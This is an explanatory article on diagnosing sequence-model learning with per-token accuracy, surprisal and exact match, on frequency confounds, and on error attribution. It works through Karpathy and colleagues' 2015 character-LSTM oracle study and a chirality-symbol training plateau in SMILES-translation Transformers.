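# Per-token accuracy curves and character-level diagnostics for sequence models

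## What per-token accuracy measures and how frequency distorts it

A sequence model is a machine-learning system that reads or writes strings, such as sentences, sums or chemical formulas. It works on tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Depending on the model, a token is a character, digit, chemical symbol, word or piece of a word. Each output token is a separate prediction with a known right answer, so researchers can score each kind of token separately. They can also score checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training, and plot each token's scores against training time as a learning curve.

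Per-token accuracy curves can help explain why overall accuracy has stalled. The model may be improving slowly at everything, or it may have learned nearly everything except one rule, whose absence spoils most of its outputs. *Difficulty in chirality recognition for Transformer architectures learning chemical structures* (Yoshikai, Mizuno and colleagues, 2024) traced one such plateau to two symbols that mark the handedness of a molecule. But tokens differ greatly in frequency, and models usually learn the common ones first, so an easy but rare token can produce the same curve as one that is hard to learn.

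### The metrics

Most sequence models generate their output from left to right. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. A decoding rule then picks one token, often the most probable, and adds it to the output. The probability of a whole output r₁…r_L after a prompt p is the product of the probabilities at each step: P(r₁ | p) × P(r₂ | p, r₁) × … × P(r_L | p, r₁…r_{L−1}). Other models, such as Google's BERT, predict a hidden token from the text on both sides. Most of the scores below also apply to these models.

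Per-token accuracy can be measured by type or by position. Accuracy by type takes one vocabulary entry, say "a", and gives the share of the places where "a" is correct at which the model predicts "a". Accuracy by position gives the share of first tokens that are right, the share of second tokens, and so on. Accuracy by position suits sequences in which each position has a fixed meaning, such as the digits of a sum. Accuracy by type suits strings in which a symbol can appear anywhere, but it counts only the places where the token belongs. A model that predicted "a" everywhere would therefore score 100% on "a", and its errors would lower only the scores of other tokens.

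Exact match, which chemistry papers call perfect accuracy, is the share of outputs in which every token is correct. Yoshikai and colleagues also compute a variant that ignores one token type. If exact match ignoring "@" is far higher than plain exact match, many outputs have errors only in "@" tokens.

Accuracy records only whether the correct token ranks first. If that token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.40 while a rival sits at 0.45, accuracy stays at zero, although the model has learned a good deal. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, use surprisal, which they define as −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model gave to the correct token. They average it over up to 512 occurrences of each word. A probability of 1 gives 0 bits, and a probability of one half gives 1 bit. Surprisal captures the change that accuracy misses in the example, falling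 from 6.6 bits to 1.3.

To compare many curves, researchers reduce each one to a learning time, the training step at which the main improvement happens, but they define it differently. Chang and Bergen fit an S-shaped curve and take the point halfway between chance and the lowest surprisal that the model reaches on the word. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, also fit an S-curve but take its centre, and they fit it to single occurrences in context instead of averaging over a type. Yoshikai and colleagues record when exact match first reaches 0.7 and 0.95. A word that the model never predicts well still has a halfway point, but accuracy on it may never reach a fixed threshold. Averaging over a type can also produce a gradual curve even if the model learns each occurrence abruptly, because it learns them at different times.

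### Why late tokens look worse

In ordinary use, a model continues from its own output, including its mistakes. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) gave an early account of how a mistake near the start puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training, which leads to further mistakes. Accuracy therefore falls at later positions. As an extreme case, suppose a model has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, and every prediction after that is wrong. Its accuracy is 99% at the first position and 67% at the fortieth, even though the fortieth prediction is no harder than the first.

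This also distorts accuracy by type, since some types tend to come late. Yoshikai and colleagues give brackets as their example, explaining that ")" scores lower than "(" in free generation because a closing bracket always follows its opening bracket. *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2021) measured precision at each output position in English-to-German translation, both with the correct preceding words and in free generation. The gap between the two widened rapidly towards the end of the sentence.

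Misalignment further distorts per-token accuracy. If the target is "frequency" and the model writes "freequency", only three of the nine positions match, although the model made a single insertion. Liu and colleagues reduced this effect by accepting a match within a window of three words. Another remedy is token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the target.

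Teacher forcing avoids both problems. The evaluator gives the model the correct preceding tokens at every step and scores only the next prediction. The name comes from training, where the same substitution is standard practice. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) describes it, from the perspective of test time, as replacing the model's own predictions with true contexts. Researchers disagree about how much harm the mismatch between training and free generation does. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) cites studies on both sides and presents its own evidence that errors accumulate and that perplexity, a standard average of predictive uncertainty, does not capture this accumulation.

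Teacher forcing is clearly the better tool for comparing one token with another, but it can overstate a model's ability on late tokens, because the correct prefix may reveal the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrate this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* with a task in which the model sees a graph with several separate paths leaving a central node, and must write out the path that leads to a given goal. Only the first step away from the centre requires planning. After that, each node has a single onward edge, so a model that receives the correct path so far can copy the next node from the list of edges. Teacher-forced accuracy can therefore be nearly perfect at every position except that first step, even when the model cannot find the goal.

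### A worked example

Suppose a model produces outputs of 40 tokens. It gets 37 of them right 99.9% of the time. Each of the other three is a choice between two symbols, and the model does no better than chance on them.

Mean per-token accuracy is (37 × 0.999 + 3 × 0.5) / 40, or 96.2%. If errors are independent, exact match is 0.999³⁷ × 0.5³, about 12%. Excluding the three two-way tokens from the check raises exact match to 0.999³⁷, about 96.4%. The table compares this model with one that has the same mean accuracy but is equally accurate on every token, and with the original model after it has learned the two-way choice.

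| Model | Mean accuracy | Exact match | Exact match ignoring the three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 tokens at 99.9%, three at 50% | 96.2% | 12% | 96.4% |
| All 40 tokens at 96.16% | 96.2% | 21% | 23% |
| All 40 tokens at 99.9% | 99.9% | 96% | 96.4% |

Mean accuracy doesn't distinguish the model that is missing one rule from the model that is slightly bad at everything. Exact match differs slightly between them, in a direction few people would guess, and the difference is clear when exact match ignores the suspect tokens. The table also shows why learning a single rule can look like a sudden jump in ability. Mean accuracy rises by less than four points, while exact match rises from 12% to 96%.

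All the exact-match figures come from multiplying per-token accuracies, which is valid only if errors at different positions are independent. With a uniform error rate ε, the probability that all L tokens are correct is (1 − ε)^L. Bachmann and Nagarajan use this formula to show that a 1% error rate gives a 0.86 chance of at least one wrong token in 200. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead propose two error rates, one for a few key tokens and a much lower one for the rest, as in the example above. They did not fit this two-rate formula to data, and they argue that real errors also cluster.

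Exact match depends heavily on how errors cluster. If the model gets the three tokens with 50% accuracy either all right or all wrong, exact match is about 48%, four times the figure for independent errors, with every per-token accuracy unchanged. If it always gets at least one of the three wrong, exact match is zero. The 96.4% chance of getting the other 37 tokens all right varies much less with clustering, because tokens with a 0.1% error rate can cause errors in at most 3.7% of outputs.

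The evidence is against token errors being independent, at least for long mechanical tasks. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three large language models on eight such tasks, including addition and list reversal, with about 200,000 prompts. They report that (1 − r)^L, which assumes independence and where r is the error rate per token, fits the measured accuracy poorly. Their analysis of the attention mechanism suggests that errors at different positions are correlated. Exact match can be measured by counting the correct outputs, so the formula is useful only as a baseline. When the measured exact match is far above the product of the per-token accuracies, errors are concentrated in the same outputs.

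During free generation, the version of the metric that ignores a token type can understate the errors that type causes. If a wrong "@" leads the model to make another mistake later in the string, the output still fails even though the metric ignores "@".

The same formula is central to a dispute about sudden gains in ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many apparent jumps between small and large models come from the metric. If per-token accuracy on a five-digit answer rises steadily from 50% to 90%, exact match rises from 3% to 59%, with most of the gain coming late. They concede in a footnote that the independence assumption "is not true" but find that the approximation reproduces the pattern. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, the jumps smoothed out. *Emergent Abilities in Large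 Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that edit distance is a doubtful measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 is off by 7,000 but gets only one token wrong.

Exact match can jump even when the model is improving smoothly, but a jump can also reflect a sudden improvement, as when the model learns the three tokens above that it had been guessing at 50/50. The per-token accuracy curves show which of the two has happened.

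### What counts as chance

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing on a two-way choice. It is well above chance on a decimal digit, where guessing gives 10%, and even further above chance on a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, where guessing gives 0.003%. Surprisal also has to be compared with chance, since uniform guessing gives 1 bit for two options and 14.9 bits for 30,000. A simple correction for accuracy is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which turns the three cases of 50% into 0, 0.44 and 0.50.

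The baseline accuracy depends on how many options the model has, which is hard to decide. A model that must write "@" or "@@" chooses from its whole vocabulary, but once it has learned that some handedness mark belongs at this point, only two candidates remain and the baseline becomes 50%. In *From Syntax to Semantics*, Li, Yoshikai and colleagues (2026) check this by counting how often the two symbols hold the top two places in the model's ranking. They also compute perplexity at these positions, defined here as the exponential of the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a fair coin flip, and a perplexity of 1 to complete certainty. This measure doesn't depend on the right answer, so a model can reach a perplexity of 1 and still be wrong.

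Accuracy needs a different baseline when the possible symbols are not equally common. If one symbol fills 90% of the slots and another fills the remaining 10%, a model that always predicts the common one scores 90% overall without having learned when to use each. Measuring accuracy separately for each symbol reveals this, because the model scores 100% on the common symbol and 0% on the rare one.

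### Zipf's law and the frequency confound

This kind of imbalance is normal in language. Under Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, the k-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. If the most common word occurs f times, the second occurs about f/2 times and the third about f/3. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* credits the stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup with perhaps the first observation of the pattern, and notes that frequency falls more steeply among very rare words. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 books, and the best version fitted a little over 40% of the texts across the whole range of frequencies.

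*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav et al., 2024) applies the 1/k rule for word frequencies to tokens. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that followed this rule exactly, the most common token would make up about 9% of all text and the top hundred about 46%. The token ranked 10,000th would appear about nine times per million tokens. Yet tokens ranked below 1,000th would make up about a third of the text, so a model cannot do well by ignoring them.

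Suppose a model needs 1,000 exposures to learn either of two tokens, A and B. Token A occurs once in every thousand tokens of training data, and token B once in every hundred thousand. If each training step covers 100,000 tokens, A appears 100 times per step and is learned at step 10, while B appears once per step and is learned at step 1,000. On a plot against training steps, B looks a hundred times harder than A, even though they are equally hard. Now suppose a third token, C, is as common as A but needs 100,000 exposures. The model also learns C at step 1,000, so we can't tell from learning times alone that B is rare and C is difficult, a problem called the frequency confound.

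One fix is to plot accuracy against exposure count, the number of times the token has occurred in the training data so far, instead of training steps. The curves for A and B then coincide, while C's remains separate. The fix is imperfect because exposures are not equivalent. By its thousandth exposure to B, the model has trained on a hundred times as much other text as it had by its thousandth exposure to A. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) also reports that the embeddings of frequent words (the lists of numbers that represent them inside a model) settle earlier in training but move less with each exposure.

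"Frequency" can mean several things, and a study that controls for one may not control for the others. A token's own frequency is how often it occurs in the training data, while its relative frequency compares it with the token it competes against. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, give the example of "combat", which is a common noun as well as a verb and occurs 102 times as often as "combats" in their training data. A model could see "combats" often enough to learn it and still assign a higher probability to "combat". The two quantities tend to rise together, so they are hard to separate by observation alone.

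The frequency of the context also matters. The word "of" is almost certain after "in spite" and much less so after "the colour", though its overall frequency is the same. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) measures several such quantities separately, including the probability of a token given the four before it, the average frequency of the words in the context, and the variety of tokens that appear near the target token across the training data.

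Token frequency can affect how well a model applies a rule, even one that is the same for every token. Copying an earlier word is the same operation whether the word is common or rare, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Niu and colleagues that the copying machinery inside language models works less well on rare tokens. A low score on rare tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the rule.

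The effect of frequency also depends on the metric. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, regenerated a grammar test with common, rare and very rare words. They measured frequency on the Zipf scale, where one point is a tenfold difference and 3 is about one occurrence per million words. Each test item pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Rarer words made sentences steadily less probable in every base model (one without further training to follow instructions), but accuracy on the pairs fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the common and the very rare words. A rare word lowers the probability of both sentences in a pair, so most of its effect cancels when they are compared, which doesn't happen when surprisal is measured on a single token.

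### The available controls

Some controls for frequency work after a model has finished training. The simplest is to plot accuracy against exposure count. Researchers can also compare tokens only within bands of similar frequency; Kunstner and colleagues use bands that each cover about a tenth of the data. Chang and Bergen regress learning time on the logarithm of frequency and study the variation that frequency doesn't explain. White and Arase build test pairs that differ only in the rule being tested and hold word frequency fixed.

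Other controls require retraining the model. Yoshikai and colleagues balanced the numbers of "@" and "@@" in the training set. Kunstner and colleagues gave rare tokens more weight in the training objective, and also changed the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters. Wei and colleagues altered the training corpus to set how often chosen verb forms occurred. This is the most demanding of these controls and the most direct test of whether frequency causes an error.

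## Sorting a character model's errors by cause: a 2015 study

Per-token scores show where a model makes errors but not why. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, an early attempt to explain such errors, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained a model to predict English text one character at a time. They then sorted its errors by the improvement that might have prevented each one, such as a better memory or more training data. The share of errors assigned to each cause depends on the order in which they checked the causes.

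### The model and what counted as an error

The model was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size list of numbers, its hidden state, from which it predicts the next token. An LSTM also has a memory cell, which it updates by the rule cₜ = f × cₜ₋₁ + i × g, where cₜ₋₁ is the old content and g is the proposed new content. The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1, and the network recomputes them at every step. While f stays near 1 and i near 0, the cell keeps its value, so it can carry information across long stretches of text. Karpathy and colleagues found one cell that kept track of being inside quotation marks for about 230 characters.

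The text was Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters long. Training used 80% of it, and the final test used 10%. The best LSTM had three layers and about 1.3 million parameters.

The model predicted each character from the true preceding text, as in teacher forcing. A character counted as an error if the model gave it a probability below 0.5, equivalent to a surprisal above 1 bit. This is stricter than accuracy, since a character with a probability of 0.45 may still be the model's top choice. By this standard, the LSTM made 140,000 errors on 330,000 test characters, or 42%.

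Karpathy and colleagues also compared the LSTM with an n-gram model, which predicts the next character from counts of what followed the same n characters in the training text. They averaged the probability that each model assigned to each type of character. On *War and Peace*, the LSTM did much better than a 20-gram model on the line break, which comes about every 70 characters. On a second dataset, the Linux source code, it did better on brackets and white space. Its advantage on the closing brace "}" was slight when the matching "{" was within 20 characters, and grew until the distance reached about 60. Frequency is unlikely to explain this, since "}" is equally common for both models. The LSTM was evidently using information from more than 20 characters back.

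### The chain of oracles

To sort the remaining errors, the researchers built a series of "oracles". Each oracle represents one possible improvement and removes every error that the improvement might have prevented. The researchers then applied the next oracle to the errors that were left. The table lists the oracles in the study's order, with approximate counts calculated from the published percentages. The last row shows the errors left after all the oracles.

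| Oracle | Errors it removes | Share | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram | Characters to which any of nine n-gram models (n = 1 to 9) gives a probability above 0.5 | 18% | 25,000 |
| Dynamic memory | Characters after the first in any word that also appears in the last n characters (n = 100 to 5,000) | 6% | 8,000 |
| Rare words | Characters in words that occur at most n times in the training text (n = 0 to 5) | 9% | 13,000 |
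| Word model | Characters straight after a space, quotation mark or newline | 37% | 52,000 |
| Punctuation, then boosts | Punctuation marks, then characters that pass 0.5 once their probability gets a fixed increase | 30% | 42,000 |

The n-gram oracle is deliberately lenient. It removes an error if any of its nine models is right, although a real system would have no way to identify the right model in advance. Even so, 18% is a notable share of the errors, because simple counts over the last nine characters could have predicted the correct character in those cases.

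The researchers based the memory oracle on a pattern they noticed in sentences such as "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him." If the LSTM mispredicted letters in the first "Mary", it almost always mispredicted the same letters in the second, making no use of the name it had just processed.

The rare-word oracle is the study's only control for frequency, and its threshold is less strict than it sounds. The training text has roughly 450,000 words, so a word that occurs five times has a frequency of about 11 per million, and an ordinary English word could fall below that in a single novel. Training also ran for up to 50 passes over the text, so the model could be trained on such a word up to 250 times. Karpathy and colleagues tried thresholds from zero to five but do not say which one produced the 9%.

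The largest category, errors at the start of a word, describes where the errors occur more than why. People have the same difficulty. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked a person to guess a passage letter by letter, revealing the right answer after each guess. The person got 89 of 129 characters right, and the errors came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways. *The predictability of letters in written english* (2007) estimates that the first letter of a word carries four to five times as much entropy (average surprisal under ideal prediction) as a letter deep inside it. No model could therefore eliminate all of the 37%, because sometimes several next words are reasonable and none has a probability above one half.

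The boost oracles at the end of the chain mostly show the effect of the cut-off. A character with a probability of 0.45 needs only a small boost to stop counting as an error, while one at 0.05 needs a large boost.

### How the order changes the shares

An error can have more than one cause. An error in the "-ing" of a rare verb may be due to the word's rarity, but a short n-gram model can often predict those letters. A surname may be rare in the training text and also appear twice on the same page. When oracles are applied in sequence, each removable error is counted only under the first oracle that can remove it.

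Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and the first three oracles can between them fix 33. Of these, 8 can be fixed only by the n-gram oracle, 2 only by the memory oracle, and 9 only by the rare-word oracle. Another 8 can be fixed by either the n-gram or the rare-word oracle, 4 by either the memory or the rare-word oracle, and 2 by either the n-gram or the memory oracle. These overlaps are invented, but applying the oracles in the study's order gives exactly the published shares.

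| Oracle | Study's order | Reverse order | Each oracle alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram | 18 | 8 | 18 |
| Dynamic memory | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Rare words | 9 | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 33 | 33 | 47 |

Reversing the order of the oracles makes rare words the largest of the three causes instead of the middle one, although the model and its errors are the same. The published share for rare words is 9%, but the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 33%, because the two earlier oracles had already removed 24% of the errors and the number of those in rare words was not recorded.

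Memory errors and rare-word errors probably overlap a lot. Church, in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (2000), measured how often words recur within news articles. The surname "Noriega" appeared in about 0.6% of the articles. If mentions were independent, two in one article would be extremely unlikely, but about three quarters of the articles that mentioned the name once mentioned it again. The chance of a second mention hardly depended on how common the word was overall. Many rare words in a novel should therefore recur nearby, and the memory oracle removes errors on their later occurrences before the rare-word oracle runs.

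Karpathy and colleagues acknowledge that the order affects the results. They started with the errors that seemed easiest to fix and ended with the hardest, so the 9% has a reasonable but narrow meaning as an estimate of how many errors in rare words would remain after better short-range prediction and a working memory. It doesn't show whether rarity causes more errors than forgetting does.

The same problem arose in computer vision, the field that inspired the analysis. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) examined a standard toolkit for diagnosing object detectors, which also fixes one kind of error after another. Swapping the order of two oracles drastically changed their apparent importance. The bias there favoured the errors fixed last, because the detection score is not a simple count and each repair changes the value of the next. *TIDE* instead applies every oracle separately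 to the original model. The last column of the table does this for the invented example. The total rises to 47 because 14 errors count twice, so the figures are no longer shares of a whole, but each can be interpreted independently of the others.

### What a larger model fixes

The researchers ran the same chain on a small LSTM with about 50,000 parameters, one twenty-sixth as many as the best model. It made 184,000 errors, 44,000 more than the best model. Of these extra errors, 36,000 were n-gram errors, the boost oracles removed 5,000, and the other 3,000 were spread fairly evenly over the remaining categories. Adding the extra errors to the best model's counts shows that the increase in size cut n-gram errors by 59%, from about 61,000 to 25,000, and all other errors together by less than 7%.

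This leads Karpathy and colleagues to suggest that further progress might need new architectures instead of larger models. In their conclusion, they also write that scaling up "almost entirely eliminates" n-gram errors, which overstates the result because 25,000 remain. The workshop version by Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2016) uses the more accurate phrase "significantly reduced".

The order of the oracles does not affect the main result, that the larger model's gains were mostly on characters that a short context can predict. The n-gram oracle came first, so its counts are the same as if it had run alone. The finding that size left rare-word errors almost unchanged is weaker, because if the larger model learned to finish rare verbs with "-ing", the gain would be counted under n-grams. Both models trained on the same novel and differed only in their number of parameters, so the comparison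 is not evidence against the proposed remedy for rare-word errors, which was more training text.

The LSTM also learned short contexts first. The researchers compared its predictions over the first three passes through the text with those of small networks that could see only the last one, two, three or four characters. It most resembled the one-character network at first, then the two-, three- and four-character networks in turn. Later language models go through similar n-gram stages.

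### Later tests of the memory errors

An oracle only estimates how much an improvement would help. In *Learning to Create and Reuse Words in Open-Vocabulary Neural Language Modeling* (2017), Kawakami, Dyer and Blunsom built two improvements of the kind the 2015 study had suggested: a hierarchical LSTM, which keeps track of words as well as characters, and a cache from which the model could copy recent words. On a set of Wikipedia articles, an ordinary LSTM averaged 1.80 bits per character, the hierarchical model 1.67, and the hierarchical model with the cache 1.50. The cache improved the score by 10% on Wikipedia but by only about 2% on an older news dataset that replaces rare words with a placeholder. These results are better evidence than the oracle's 6% that character LSTMs had a weakness in memory, and they suggest that much of the resulting error was on rare words.

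The 2015 study defined memory errors loosely. Its memory oracle removes errors inside any word that has appeared recently, however common. Kawakami and colleagues' model similarly used its cache not only for surnames such as "Lesnar" but also for "the" and "of", which are nearly always among the recent words.

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, avoid this by combining recency and rarity in one definition. They select tokens that complete a pair already seen in the same passage, but only if that pair occurred at most 1,250 times in training. This excludes common pairs such as "of the", which a model could have memorised. The study compared models that use attention, which lets them look back directly at earlier tokens, with models that need less compute and use gated convolutions, which combine tokens through fixed filters. The selected tokens made up 6.4% of the text and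 accounted for 82% of the average gap between the two kinds of model. An attention model with 70 million parameters predicted these tokens better than a convolutional model with 1.4 billion.

That result supports the 2015 suggestion that a model's architecture can matter more than its size for this kind of error. Karpathy and colleagues had proposed letting the model attend to its recent history. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that LSTMs matched Transformers, the standard attention-based design, on tokens early in the context but fell behind on later ones.

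More recent work uses regression instead of a chain of oracles. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares a Transformer with a hybrid that mixes attention and recurrent layers, both with about 7 billion parameters. Li and Merrill calculated the difference between the two models' losses (surprisal in natural-log units) on every token, then estimated how it varied with the token's part of speech, frequency, position, average difficulty and repetition of earlier text. The regression estimates all these effects together, so the results don't depend on the order in which causes are checked. The hybrid's advantage was larger on content words, such as nouns and verbs, than on function words, such as "the" and "of", even after controlling for the other factors.

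They also tested a purely recurrent model with 1 billion parameters. Its average loss was close to that of a Transformer of the same size, but it was consistently worse at completing five-token sequences that had already appeared in the text. Recurrent models have changed a great deal since 2015, but the weakness that Karpathy and colleagues saw with "Mary" is still measurable.

Regression also has trouble determining which of two causes matters when they nearly always occur together. For example, a token that completes a repeated sixteen-token sequence also completes a repeated fifteen-token one. This is partly why Li and Merrill's estimates become less certain for long repetitions.

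## Chirality symbols in chemical strings: finding the cause of a training plateau

In English text, several causes can make the same letter hard to predict, which is why the shares in the 2015 study depended on the order of the oracles. Chemical notation makes diagnosis easier because each symbol has a fixed meaning. Yoshikai and colleagues trained Transformers on chemical strings, and some of the models stopped improving for most of the training run. The researchers traced the plateau to two symbols, then checked whether their frequency could explain it.

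### SMILES and chirality

SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System) represents a molecule as a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, "=" stands for a double bond, parentheses enclose side branches, and a pair of matching digits joins two atoms to close a ring. Most hydrogen atoms are left implicit, so ethanol is "CCO". A string can start from any atom, so one molecule has many valid strings. Software applies a fixed rule to choose one of them, the canonical SMILES. Numbering the atoms arbitrarily instead gives a randomised SMILES string, which lists them in a different order.

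A chiral molecule differs from its mirror image as a left hand differs from a right. The two forms, called enantiomers, have the same atoms and bonds, but no rotation turns one into the other. Li and colleagues point out that enantiomers can differ greatly in their effects as drugs and in their toxicity.

Chirality usually comes from a carbon atom with four different neighbours. SMILES marks such an atom with "@" or "@@". Seen from the neighbour that comes first in the string, the other three, taken in the order the string lists them, run anticlockwise for "@" and clockwise for "@@".

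The mark therefore depends on the order of the atoms in the string as well as on the molecule. Swapping two neighbours in the string turns a clockwise order into an anticlockwise one, so the mark must change for the string to describe the same molecule. The table shows three strings for one enantiomer of the amino acid alanine.

| String | Neighbours of the central atom, in order | Swaps from the canonical order | Mark |
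|---|---|---|---|
| C[C@H](N)C(=O)O (canonical) | CH₃, H, N, COOH | 0 | @ |
| N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O | N, H, CH₃, COOH | 1 | @@ |
| OC(=O)[C@H](C)N | COOH, H, CH₃, N | 2 | @ |

The mark flips only when the number of swaps is odd. Of the 24 possible orders of four neighbours, 12 require a flip, so a model that copied the mark from one string to another would be right about half the time if the orders were random.

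### The translation task

Yoshikai and colleagues trained each model to translate a randomised SMILES string into the canonical string for the same molecule. Their wider aim was to describe molecules numerically. A model that translates correctly has to represent which atoms share bonds, and chemists can use that internal representation to predict properties such as solubility.

The model follows the original 2017 Transformer design. A six-layer encoder processes the randomised string, and a six-layer decoder generates the canonical string one token at a time. The vocabulary has fewer than 40 tokens, including separate tokens for "@" and "@@".

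The training data came from ZINC-15, a database of about a billion molecules. The researchers selected about 30 million molecules with 3 to 50 atoms other than hydrogen. They took up to 460,000 molecules of each string length so that medium-sized molecules would not make up most of the data. They kept 9,057 molecules for testing, which is 0.03% of the total (the "3%" in the paper is an error).

Each training step covered about 400 molecules, and one pass through the data took about 74,000 steps. Training stopped at 80,000 steps at the latest, so few molecules came up twice. In experiments with small datasets, a model can memorise its training examples long before it learns the general rule, which produces a late jump in test accuracy. Early memorisation cannot explain a plateau here, because so few examples were repeated.

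### The plateau

Per-token accuracy soon approached 100%. Exact-match accuracy rose more slowly, even in runs that went smoothly. The batch sizes imply an average of about 60 tokens per molecule, so one wrong token in a molecule of that length lowers its per-token accuracy by less than two percentage points.

The researchers then repeated the training with 14 sets of random initial weights and two orderings of the data, for a total of 28 runs. In many runs, exact match climbed steadily to about 95%. In others, it stayed near 60% from about step 10,000 to step 70,000, then jumped to nearly 100%. Some runs were still stuck when training ended. The training loss fell sharply when exact match jumped, so the model's predictions had improved and the jump was not just an effect of an all-or-nothing metric.

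Whether a run stalled depended mostly on its initial weights. Runs that shared initial weights progressed similarly under both data orders, and the average learning times for the two orders did not differ significantly. Token frequency could still explain why chirality was the weak point, but it could not by itself explain why only some runs stalled, because all 28 runs used the same training set.

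Two other measures did not reveal the problem. One was the similarity between the molecular fingerprints of the output and the target. A fingerprint is a list of the small structures a molecule contains, such as particular rings or groups of atoms. Similarity came close to its maximum when exact match was only about 30%, and also did so early in a stalled run. The fingerprints the researchers used ignore chirality in their standard forms, so they could not have detected confusion between mirror images. The calculation also excluded every molecule for which the model had written an invalid string at any checkpoint, which probably removed many of the harder ones.

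The other measure was performance on six sets of property-prediction tasks, using the encoder's representation of each molecule. Scores were about as good early in training, or even before it, as at the end. The main exception was lipophilicity (how readily a substance dissolves in fat), where the score levelled off by step 6,000. Scores also did not rise with training in the stalled run that the researchers examined, so these benchmarks would not have revealed that one run had stalled and another had not.

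### Locating the errors

The researchers used three diagnostics to find the cause. They first recomputed exact match while ignoring each character in the vocabulary in turn. During the plateau, "@" and "@@" accounted for a large number of failures.

Ignoring one character at a time can understate the combined effect of two characters that a model confuses with each other. Suppose the correct string contains one "@" and one "@@", and the model swaps them. Ignoring either mark alone removes one error, but the output still fails because of the other.

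Next, they measured the model's accuracy on each character under teacher forcing. Accuracy on "@" and "@@" rose more slowly than on other characters in both smooth and stalled runs, and was still relatively low when exact match had reached 90%. Chirality was thus hard for the model in general, and the plateau was an extreme form of a delay that occurred in every run they examined.

The correct prefix is less likely to reveal a chirality mark than to reveal the answer in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task. In the canonical string for alanine, "C[C@H](N)C(=O)O", the mark comes before three of the four neighbours. The decoder has to choose the mark before writing the atoms whose order determines it, so the correct prefix is not enough to determine the choice. The prefix may help a little in molecules with several marks, because some ring systems allow only certain combinations.

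Finally, the researchers sorted the outputs into three groups: correct strings, strings whose only errors were "@" for "@@" or "@@" for "@", and strings with any other error. Most of the failures during the plateau belonged to the second group. Unlike ignoring one mark at a time, this count covers confusion in both directions. It is also conservative, because outputs in which a wrong mark led to a different mistake went into the third group.

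The count is the most direct evidence of the three. It shows that the model got everything else in those outputs right, like the model in the earlier worked example that was missing one rule.

### Checking for frequency

Frequency could have caused the delay in two ways. If one mark were much more common than the other, the model might have predicted the common one by default. If both marks were rare compared with other characters, the model might have needed more training steps to get enough examples of them. Four checks help assess these possibilities.

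| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Count "@" and "@@" in the canonical strings of the training set | "@@" is slightly more common |
| Train on data with equal numbers of "@" and "@@" (5 runs) | Some runs still stall |
| Train on data with half of the unmarked molecules removed (14 runs) | No significant improvement |
| Plot the accuracy of each character against its frequency | The marks do worse than characters of similar frequency |

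The counts and the balanced dataset are good evidence that the model wasn't falling back on the more common mark. A model that always wrote "@@" would make errors only where "@" was correct, but Yoshikai and colleagues found errors in both directions. The stalled runs on balanced data show that a plateau can occur without an overall imbalance between the marks. Five runs are too few to show whether balancing makes a plateau less likely.

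One mark can also be more common than the other in particular contexts, even when their totals are equal. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of amino acids with the same handedness. If many molecules in a dataset contain chains of these amino acids, one mark will be far more common there, and a model can predict it correctly without working out the handedness. The balanced dataset equalised the two marks across all molecules but did not remove such patterns.

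The dataset enriched in chiral molecules was meant to test whether more training on such molecules would help, but it is a weaker test than it seems. Yoshikai and colleagues say the new dataset contains about 135,000 molecules, but that figure must refer to batches, because they also say the dataset lasted about 67,500 steps with two batches per step. The original dataset filled 147,946 batches, so removing half of the unmarked molecules shrank the data by only about 9%. This implies that marked molecules already accounted for about 82% of the tokens, and that the removal raised their share to about 90%.

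The marks themselves became only about 10% more frequent. If learning time depended only on the number of exposures, a plateau that ended at step 70,000 would have ended at about step 64,000. That change would have been hard to detect, because the end of the plateau varied by tens of thousands of steps between runs with different initial weights. The null result rules out a large benefit from slightly richer data, but it is only weak evidence about the effect of frequency. Making marked molecules much rarer would have been more informative, because they were already so common.

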